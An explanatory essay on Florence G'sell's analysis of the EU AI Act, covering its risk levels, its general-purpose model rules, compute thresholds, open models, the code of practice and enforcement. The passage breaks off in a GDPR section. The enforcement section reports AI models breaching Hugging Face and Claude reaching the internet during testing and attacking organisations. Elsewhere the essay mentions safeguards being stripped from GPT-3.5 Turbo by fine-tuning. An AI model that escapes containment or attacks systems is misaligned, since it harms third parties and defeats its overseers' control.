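# Florence G'sell on the EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose AI models

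## G'sell's work and the AI Act's four risk levels

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties start in stages after that date. It applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever the company is based, and to companies abroad whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. The Act sorts AI systems by how dangerous their intended use is and sets stricter duties for the more dangerous ones. Florence G'sell, a French law professor who leads the Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies at Stanford, has analysed the law since before it was final.

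G'sell came to AI from private law. According to her Stanford profile, she first worked on tort law (the law of compensation for harm), court systems and comparative law, then moved to digital regulation, including online platforms, blockchain, and the digital policies of the EU and the United States. She is a professor at the University of Lorraine, on leave, and led the Digital Governance and Sovereignty Chair at Sciences Po in Paris from 2019 to 2025. She first came to Stanford as a visiting professor in 2023, and is also a fellow of the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris. Her newest research, on whether insurers can cover the risks of AI, is related to her early work on tort law.

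G'sell analyses the Act in five texts. The longest is *Regulating under Uncertainty*, a survey of AI governance around the world. She issued a draft in July 2024, and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center published a revised edition that September. *An Overview of the European Union Framework Governing Generative AI Models and Systems* (2024) is a work in progress on the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in March 2024. In October 2024, she and a co-author compared the Act with SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the state's governor had vetoed. A September 2025 article discusses the ageing of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The latest is a June 2026 interview with the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, *Regulating AI in a fragmented world*.

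### Rules before certainty

In the 2024 report, G'sell places governments on a spectrum by how much they leave to companies. The United States is at one end, with a mostly laissez-faire approach. In 2023 the White House asked leading AI companies for voluntary commitments, which she calls "encouraged self-regulation" because the government requested them but they were not binding. China is at the other end, with a command-and-control approach based on binding rules and a state register to which providers must report their algorithms. The EU is in between. Much of the AI Act is ordinary binding law with fines, but parts of it are co-regulation, in which public authorities set duties and work out the details with the companies concerned.

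G'sell's spectrum is a simplification, and her later remarks don't fully fit it. In the Renaissance Numérique interview, she described the Chinese model, apart from its surveillance duties, as quite flexible, with non-binding guidelines and a lot of dialogue between companies and the regulator. That description seems to put China nearer the middle of the spectrum. It seems safer to read the spectrum as a ranking of how much binding law each government imposes, rather than how regulators and companies deal with each other in practice.

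Each approach to regulation has drawbacks. Self-regulation leaves the rules to the people who know the technology best, and industry pays for it, but these people are competing for market share and no outside authority checks that they keep their promises. Co-regulation adds an outside authority, but companies can still out-argue and steer it because they know more than it does. Binding law can compel disclosure and punish violations, but lawmakers depend on the firms they want to regulate for information. As evidence, G'sell cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 51 notable machine-learning models from industry in 2023 and 15 from universities. Compliance costs also burden small firms more than large ones. Laws become outdated too, and her example is the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016 and which fits generative AI badly.

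She argues that governments should regulate anyway because they "cannot wait until they have perfect and complete information". By then, she writes, it may be too late to steer the technology away from unacceptable harm. She also warns that regulation can be counterproductive if lawmakers do it badly. At a Stanford event in October 2024, she sounded less settled, speaking of "a complicated dilemma" for regulators, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report Unpacks Governance Strategies and Risk Analysis for Generative AI*.

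It is a good argument for acting early against irreversible harms. It is weaker for harms that a later law could still remedy, and it does not help in choosing between one early rule and another. The AI Act's history illustrates both halves of her position. The Commission published its proposal nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the text did not explicitly address generative AI. Lawmakers had acted early and then had to rework part of the law during the negotiations.

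### The four levels

The Act takes its method from EU product safety law, where the rules for a product depend on what its maker intends it for.

Article 5 bans uses with unacceptable risk, the highest of the four levels. The usual example is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personality and then treating them worse in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. The ban also covers predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

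High-risk systems may go on the market, but only after a good deal of work. A system can land here by two routes. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already sends to an outside assessor, as with some medical devices and lifts. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III of the Act, a list that covers education, hiring, credit, policing, border control and the courts, among other areas. Software that sorts CVs is on it. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, must then:

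- manage the system's risks, and use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs;
- design the system so that a person can understand its anomalies, overrule it and stop it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

For most uses on the list the provider certifies its own conformity, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in a public database. G'sell notes that an outside assessor is compulsory only in very limited cases, for biometric systems. After the sale the provider must report serious incidents. Public bodies, banks and insurers that use certain high-risk systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start. (The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties.)

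The Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment that a person will make. The provider therefore has to consider both what the decision is about and how much the system's output will influence it.

The third level, limited or transparency risk, mostly imposes disclosure duties. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative systems must mark the output as machine-made in a form that software can detect, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it.

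All other AI systems are minimal risk, and the Act adds no duties for them. Spam filters are the usual example. According to the Commission, most AI systems in use in the EU are in this category.

The Commission depicts the four risk levels as a pyramid. G'sell finds the drawing clear but objects that it hides the overlaps between levels. A chatbot in a school or a court, for example, may fall under both the transparency and high-risk rules, and its provider must then meet both sets of duties. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more basic criticism. He argues that the Act falls short of real risk-based regulation because, among other reasons, its categories are closed and pre-defined, it lacks an analysis of risks against benefits, and it relies too little on empirical evidence. The Commission can partly address the problem of closed categories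 by updating the list of high-risk uses without a new law, but it cannot add a fifth risk level that way.

### One model, three products

The four risk levels apply to AI systems, not AI models. A model is the trained component, which needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system that people can use.

The first company makes a spam filter, in which the model reads and sorts incoming email. This use is minimal risk, so the Act imposes no further obligations on the company.

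The second company uses the model to run a chatbot on a shop's website. Customers might mistake the chatbot for an employee, so the company must design it so that they know they are talking to an AI. The company must also mark the chatbot's text as AI-generated.

The third company uses the model to rank job applicants. Hiring is on the Annex III list, and a ranking shapes who gets an interview, so the company could hardly claim that its tool performs a narrow procedural task. It must therefore meet all the high-risk duties, which include checking its data for bias, keeping logs, writing the documentation, and giving recruiters a way to understand a ranking and disregard it.

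All three cases involve the same model and differ only in its intended use. The design is appealing because the maker of the spam filter does not have to follow rules meant for the dangers of automated hiring.

A system's risk level can also change with its use. Anyone who turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. So does a company that substantially modifies a system that was already high-risk. G'sell expects this to affect small businesses most, because they mostly adapt other companies' models and would have to manage risks from training data and design choices they had no part in.

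### One law in place of 27

G'sell defends the Act most plainly as a single law for the whole EU. In the Renaissance Numérique interview, she says her go-to argument in Silicon Valley is that the EU legislated so that France, Italy and Germany would not each do so, and companies would not face 27 different AI laws. She can point to the United States, where technology executives complain about the number of state laws. Under the Act, the company with the hiring tool can sell it in Lisbon and Helsinki under the same definition of high risk.

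Companies agree with her up to a point. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, draws on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The participants came from banking, healthcare, manufacturing, technology and other sectors, and from civil society. They welcomed the Act partly because it is an EU-wide law instead of a set of national approaches, and companies generally supported its risk-based approach. But they found it hard to tell which systems count as high-risk. They also described several layers of regulation, having to document and report the same facts more than once, definitions that conflict from one law to the next, and authorities that do not coordinate.

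Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are or what they cost. The researchers chose participants for variety, not at random, and the German AI Association supported the study. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so companies were describing their preparations and fears, not their experience of enforcement. Like industry, civil society groups wanted harmonised standards and timely guidance, but they also defended the Act and warned against using "simplification" to weaken people's rights.

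The GDPR and the AI Act can overlap when an employer rejects an applicant whom the hiring tool ranked low. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and G'sell reads it as already guaranteeing an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation when a decision is based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human made the final choice. Apart from this wider reach, she finds it unclear what Article 86 adds. The employer has to work out how much of the decision the recruiter really made and which of the two laws applies.

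Overlapping laws don't have to create double work. For example, a high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Hacker and colleagues want more provisions like this, which would simplify the rules by untangling duties rather than removing them.

These complaints do not refute G'sell's argument, because she compares the Act with 27 national laws, while the companies compare it with a coherent body of EU rules that does not exist. Without the Act, they would still have to comply with the GDPR and the product laws, and quite possibly with national AI laws as well. But practice may still differ between countries under the Act. National authorities supervise most AI systems, many member states have been late in setting those authorities up, and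 G'sell expected in 2024 that civil liability would continue to vary by country.

### A model with no intended use

The language model in the example had no intended use until somebody built a product with it. G'sell concludes that the four levels cannot precisely regulate a foundation model, a large model that can serve many purposes, before anyone has adapted it to a particular one. Its developer cannot say whether it will filter spam or rank applicants, and such models can take on new tasks in ways that are hard to predict. Companies further down the supply chain know the use, but they did not choose the training data and may have no way to examine them.

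The negotiators wrote separate duties for general-purpose models that apply to the model itself, whatever product it goes into. Lawmakers could instead have declared all such models high-risk, but as G'sell points out, that would have meant giving up a classification based on sectors and uses. Every product built on these models, including spam filters, would also have contained a high-risk component. If lawmakers had left the risk levels unchanged, a developer who only supplied the model would have had no duties until another company found a use for it.

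## The rules for general-purpose AI models, added during the negotiations

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2023 deal

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for models that can serve many purposes. OpenAI was lobbying on this question before it released ChatGPT. G'sell recounts that in September 2022 the company argued, in a white paper sent to EU institutions, that its GPT-3 model should not count as high-risk merely because customers could use it in high-risk ways.

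ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the Act on 6 December 2022. It proposed that general-purpose systems meet requirements similar to those for high-risk systems whenever someone might use them for a high-risk purpose. Parliament's text of June 2023 went further. It would have required the developers of "foundation models" to write technical documentation, check that their datasets were suitable, run a quality management system and register each model in an EU database.

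The two institutions then had to negotiate a single text, with the Commission taking part. France, Germany and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models, while Parliament wanted the same duties for all of them. Spain, which chaired the Council, proposed stricter rules for "very capable" models, meaning those that go beyond the state of the art and that their developers may not fully understand. Nobody had good tools for predicting or measuring such capabilities, so Spain suggested using training compute instead. It also proposed stricter rules for systems with a very large reach, for example 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users.

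The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. Under it, every provider of a general-purpose model would have some duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" would have more. Compute became the main test for systemic risk, and the number of users became one of several secondary criteria.

### From uses to the technology

G'sell reads these additions as "shifting the focus from specific use cases to the technology itself". She thinks the change was necessary because nobody can list the future uses of a general-purpose model. Lawmakers can still regulate the model that all those uses will share without knowing what the uses will be.

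This argument is about what lawmakers can know. It doesn't assume that models are dangerous in themselves, and it leaves room for rules on uses. The word "shift" is a little too strong, because the four risk levels stayed in the law. G'sell uses the more accurate term "dual approach" in the conclusion to her chapter on the Act. A company that builds a chatbot on a systemic-risk model must follow the rules for chatbots, while the model's developer must follow the rules for models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, likewise describes the Act as regulating systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

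### What every provider must do

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream systems. Most foundation models fit this definition, according to RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*. Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties under Article 53.

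The first obligation is to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The documentation covers the model's architecture, its training methods, the origin of the data, the compute used and the energy consumed. G'sell finds some of this vague. The Act doesn't specify whether the energy figure is for training the model or running it, and a provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the compute used.

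Providers must also give information to companies that want to build the model into their own products. This duty supports the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The company with the hiring tool in the earlier example can hardly meet those requirements without knowing the model's limitations and something about its training data.

The other two duties concern training data. A provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting machine-readable notices from rights holders who don't want anyone to mine their work. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. G'sell thinks it would be enough for the summary to list the main databases, without naming every website.

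Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the copyright duty to any provider that markets a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. An American developer that trained its model entirely in the United States would then have to honour opt-outs under European law. G'sell doubts that a recital can do this, since recitals explain binding rules rather than create them. She thinks the EU's text and data mining rules should for now cover only training with some connection to EU territory, such as scraping European websites.

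These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. This reading would fit G'sell's argument for regulating the technology, since a model's capabilities do not depend on whether outsiders can buy access to it.

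### Which models have systemic risk

A model can enter the upper tier in two ways under Article 51. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The Commission can also place a model in the tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

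A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission. It can then try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk because of some specific characteristic.

Providers in the upper tier have all the Article 53 duties and four more under Article 55:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
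- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Adversarial testing was already a common voluntary practice among companies, and G'sell notes that the Act makes it a legal obligation. The Act mostly leaves it to the codes of practice to set out how providers can prove they have met these duties.

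The provider is supposed to look for systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that use the model. The preamble gives examples as different as help with chemical weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, disinformation and discrimination.

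*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds it confusing that this definition is separate from the classification rule in Article 51. It proposes reading the two together, so that a model is classified only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. This reading fits the provider's right to contest the classification, which would have little purpose if capability alone were enough. G'sell also finds the term "systemic risk" ambiguous. The drafters borrowed it from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, instead of choosing a more common term such as "frontier models". In 2024 she expected later Commission acts to make the rules more specific.

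### The compute threshold in practice

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. It is easy to confuse with FLOPS, operations per second, which measures how fast a computer works. (A footnote in G'sell's draft gives this second definition, but the Act counts the total.) For a language model, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

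Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. The 6 is there because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

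This is 63% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is well above it:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

These are the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights (trained parameters) Meta released for download. The smaller model would also exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

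Very few models exceeded the 10^25 threshold when lawmakers chose it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that, as of July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially crossed it, and outside estimates put a few more above it. G'sell called the threshold relatively high. Some scholars wanted to lower it to 10^24, which would also have covered the 70-billion-parameter model, while France wanted to raise it. She thought the Commission would likely change the threshold.

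The Commission had not done so by May 2026, when *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10^25. Meanwhile, the number of models above it has grown. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put it at about 30 publicly available models in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Steady growth from the April 2025 count to that median would give about 65 at the end of 2026, but this figure is an interpolation, and the forecast itself extrapolates from older trends. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also warns that the number of models above the threshold is not the same as the number the Act covers.

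The growth exposes a mismatch inside Article 51, which defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the day but sets a fixed threshold. A model that barely crosses 10^25 today may be far behind the leaders, yet the Act still presumes that it matches them. Raising the threshold would bring the presumption back into line with the definition. But a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become less dangerous because a better one exists, which is a reason to leave the threshold alone. The Commission can adjust it, but would have to decide whether to judge a model's danger by comparison with the leading models or by what the model can do.

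A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. G'sell writes that nobody has confirmed the assumption that the models trained with the most compute are the most dangerous, and she expects experts to find better criteria. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because of the type of data it takes in and produces. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as an example of inputs and outputs to consider. The Act can therefore cover such a model, but only if the Commission identifies it and justifies the designation.

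### Open models

The Act exempts developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, from two of the four basic duties: preparing technical documentation and giving information to downstream companies. These developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

A model meets the Act's open-source conditions only if its licence allows people to use, modify and distribute it, and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The developer also cannot charge for the model or make money from it indirectly, for example through paid technical support. G'sell notes that Meta's licence for Llama 2 required a fee from developers with more than 700 million users and prohibited using Llama 2 to train other models. A licence like that would probably not meet the Act's conditions.

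The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If the 70-billion-parameter model met the conditions, its developer would be exempt from the two documentation duties. The developer of the 405-billion-parameter model would have all the duties of both tiers, no matter how open its licence was. G'sell expects these duties to be harder to enforce for open models.

Her account of the dangers explains why. A company that offers a closed model through its own servers can watch for abuse, cut off malicious users and fix a flaw for everyone at once. A developer that has published the weights can't reliably do any of this. After Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, users quickly adapted it to make sexually explicit pictures. Meta published a guide to responsible use with Llama 2, but others soon posted an "uncensored" version without the safety features.

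Open models also have advantages. They increase competition in a market that a few large companies might otherwise control, and outside researchers can examine them properly. A fault that appears in one copy does not spread to the others, but a fault in the original spreads to every copy, and each user has to fix it separately. Closed models can also be tampered with. G'sell cites researchers who removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's customisation service, using ten examples at a cost of less than $0.20.

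She concludes that no one can yet say for certain whether open models pose greater risks. That was a fair conclusion in 2024, when Stanford's AI Index put the median performance advantage of closed models at 24.2%. The gap matters because a weak model without safeguards can do only limited damage. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as rapidly closing the gap, and stresses that nobody can contain them after release. The benefits of open models also grow with capability, so this doesn't prove that they are more dangerous overall. But it does make evaluation before release more important, because a developer who later finds a serious danger can stop distributing the model but cannot get the copies back.

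### Unknown uses and unknown harms

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, starts from the same uncertainty as G'sell but recommends nearly the opposite policy. Risk management means identifying a possible harm, estimating it and reducing it. Howell argues that it cannot prevent harms nobody can know about in advance, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns to use the technology. If future uses are unknowable, a developer required to "assess and mitigate" their risks has to guess what those risks are. Howell prefers rules for specific uses to generic ones.

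Howell is right about part of Article 55. G'sell acknowledges in her own report that testing cannot eliminate the risk because nobody can try every possible input. But the other duties depend much less on foresight. Good cybersecurity helps against thieves whatever they plan to do with a stolen model, and incident reports can reveal harms that nobody predicted. Developers can also test for some dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical weapons, without knowing what products the model will go into. Rules for specific uses do little to address that danger because they rely on providers to register high-risk systems, which someone trying to make a weapon would not do.

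Hiring supports Howell's argument better. Whether a ranking tool is unfair depends on the job, the applicants and what the recruiter does with the result, and the developer of the underlying model knows none of this. The Act deals with such cases mainly through the high-risk rules. G'sell's "dual approach" fits both examples, which makes it easier to defend than a full shift to regulating technology.

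Her argument explains the line between the two tiers less well. Nobody can list the future uses of either the 70-billion-parameter model or the larger one. Unpredictable uses are therefore a reason to put duties on every general-purpose model, as Article 53 does, but they don't explain why only some developers have to evaluate their models and report incidents. To justify that difference, lawmakers also had to assume that more capable models are more dangerous, and they needed a way to measure capability. G'sell accepts that the most capable models need attention but doubts the measure lawmakers chose.

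CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, warns of gaps when a serious incident involves a model below the systemic-risk tier or a use that is not high-risk. For example, a shop's chatbot might run on a model below that tier and give a customer dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products. The chatbot would not be high-risk, and the model's developer would have only limited duties to help fix the problem after the sale. Parliament's 2023 text would have given this developer more duties, so the gap results partly from the compromise rather than from regulating models as such.

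A compute threshold is also hard to reconcile with technological neutrality, the principle that a law should treat the same result the same way regardless of the technique used. Two models could have equal capabilities, one from a huge training run and the other from better data and methods with a tenth of the compute, and the Act would presume systemic risk only for the first. G'sell can reply that the Commission may designate the second, but the Commission would need reliable evidence of what the model can do, and the Act uses compute because such evidence was lacking.

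CERRE is also concerned that the Act assumes a fairly orderly supply chain, with a model's developer at one end and its users at the other. In practice, developers increasingly train models on the output of other models, and many companies combine several models in one service. This complicates the argument that lawmakers who cannot follow every use of a model can at least regulate the model itself. If something goes wrong in a service built from three models, each trained partly on the output of others, the AI Office may first have to establish which model caused the problem and which provider had a duty to prevent it.

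## The codes of practice, and who checks the developers

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to use state-of-the-art evaluation methods, but it does not define them. The Act leaves much of this detail to codes of practice, voluntary documents that providers can follow to show that they comply. The think tank interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* explains this choice as a way to avoid both rules so specific that they may be obsolete before they apply and rules so vague that companies don't know what compliance looks like.

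### How a code works

Neither the Council nor Parliament had proposed codes of practice for these models. The idea seems to come from an informal November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of binding rules for foundation models. The negotiators kept the binding rules and added the codes.

Under Article 56, the AI Office organises the drafting of the codes of practice and can invite providers of general-purpose models to take part. Civil society groups, academics and other experts may support the work. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assess whether the codes adequately cover the Act's duties. If nobody produces an adequate code, the Commission can write common rules itself, which gives companies a reason to cooperate.

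A provider that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission may still find that the provider broke the law. The Commission has said that it will generally trust signatories more and focus on whether they keep their commitments. It may also take those commitments into account when setting a fine. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but can show compliance in another way, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out. Such a provider must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information.

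This is close to what G'sell means by co-regulation, since the legislature set the duties and left the details to a process that includes the companies. Her 2024 report predates the final code, and she does not appear to have commented on it since. *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (G'sell, 2025), published two months after the code, discusses the AI Office and its advisory bodies but not the code. She did not mention the code in the June 2026 interview either.

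### The code of July 2025

The Act allowed nine months for the first code. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024, and more than 1,400 stakeholders eventually contributed, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Thirteen unpaid independent experts wrote three drafts and a final version, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, two months late.

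The experts could adopt rules without the participants' consent, even rules that most of them disliked. Companies have much more control over codes of conduct under the GDPR, which they or their trade associations draft themselves. But the experts still had to consider what developers would accept, because a code that no major developer signed would have been of little use. The final text probably already reflected this, since the main signatures and the official assessment followed within about three weeks.

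The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers the policy that every provider must have. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. (The public summary of training content is separate. The AI Office wrote a template for it that all providers must use, whether they sign or not.)

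One commitment in the safety chapter covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, explains that a provider must assign people to oversee risks, to own them, to support and monitor their management, and to provide assurance that this management works. The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is far more specific than the Act, but it regulates how a company organises itself and does not set how much risk the company may take.

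Twenty-six companies responded to the invitation to sign, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and smaller European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission accepted this, but xAI must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

### Who gains from vague rules

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which compares AI rules in five jurisdictions, cites G'sell's report on the danger of regulatory capture, where companies come to steer the regulator that is supposed to control them. The paper warns that civil society groups may stay out of lawmaking if they cannot tell binding rules from voluntary ones or keep up with the changes, which leaves companies with more influence.

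Civil society took part in drafting the code, but with less access than model providers. Providers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Other participants mostly met the chairs in four large online sessions, where few could speak, although they could ask for separate meetings. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. The Act partly supports special treatment for providers because it gives them a stronger role than other groups. They are also the only ones who can sign the code, and they know the technology best. G'sell worries that this knowledge also lets them out-argue a regulator.

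*Regulating emerging technologies*, a study of the drafting process, found that smaller firms preferred legal certainty, while larger and influential AI developers often preferred uncertainty. According to the study, this is because nobody has good information about the risks of a new technology, but regulators still treat some companies as experts. Those companies then have considerable control over the facts that determine the legal outcome.

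Under the duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations, a leading developer with a large testing team can argue that its own methods are the state of the art, and an authority without a comparable team will struggle to dispute this. A small developer cannot make that argument and would rather have a list of tests that it can run and pay for. ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, asked for templates, checklists and predictable timelines.

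The evidence covers only what companies preferred, not what they obtained. CCIA (2024), a technology industry association that represents large companies, also publicly listed legal certainty among the things that would decide whether the code succeeded. The two findings may be compatible, because a company could want certainty that following the code will protect it from fines and still want room to decide what following it involves.

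*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that regulators and companies need uncertainty, within reasonable bounds, because they learn how to apply abstract requirements by negotiating over them. That seems right while testing methods are still changing. But this negotiation works only if the regulator can tell a good technical argument from a self-serving one, so the case for a flexible code depends heavily on who works at the AI Office.

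### Enforcement since August 2026

G'sell's 2024 report made a similar point about AI law in general. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's summary, enforcement may be at least as crucial as legislation, and governments will need AI experts, who are scarce and can be costly.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

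The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first tool, and reserves the formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient. Co-regulation thus continues after the drafting has ended. The dialogues may help officials learn efficiently, but outsiders cannot easily see what the companies promised or whether the officials pressed them.

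The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The AI Office has also set up channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream companies, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

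Two incidents that summer presented a harder case. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked them for information in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked for more detail about the number of incidents, any effects in the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

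As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during tests. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of that question. Andrš's argument that the Act can cover unreleased models would help the Commission. If that argument fails,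 the Act would have little force before a model's release, when its developer knows least about what it can do.

The Commission may at least have plenty of time to impose fines. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft procedural rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit, up to a maximum of ten years.

Staffing is a more immediate problem. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and two other organisations also wrote an open letter to EU leaders in 2026. According to Uuk's summary, the letter says the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves,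 and the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results. For example, someone has to be able to check a developer's report that a model fell just short of the threshold of 10^25 operations. The report and the letter reach a diagnosis close to G'sell's, but they don't independently confirm each other because Pour Demain was behind both.

### Why the GDPR fits generative AI badly

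Technical staff can apply a law well only if its concepts fit the technology. In her 2025 article, G'sell examines three GDPR rules whose concepts she thinks no longer fit.

First, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis. A developer that scrapes the web cannot ask millions of people for consent. Consent must also be tied to a specific purpose, and nobody knows all the purposes of a general-purpose model. The main alternative is "legitimate interest", but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice refused to let Meta rely on it for tracking users to target advertising. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, accepted it for AI development, provided that the developer has a legitimate aim, cannot reasonably achieve that aim with less personal data, and shows that people's rights do not outweigh it. G'sell thinks these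 case-by-case assessments leave a lot of room for litigation.

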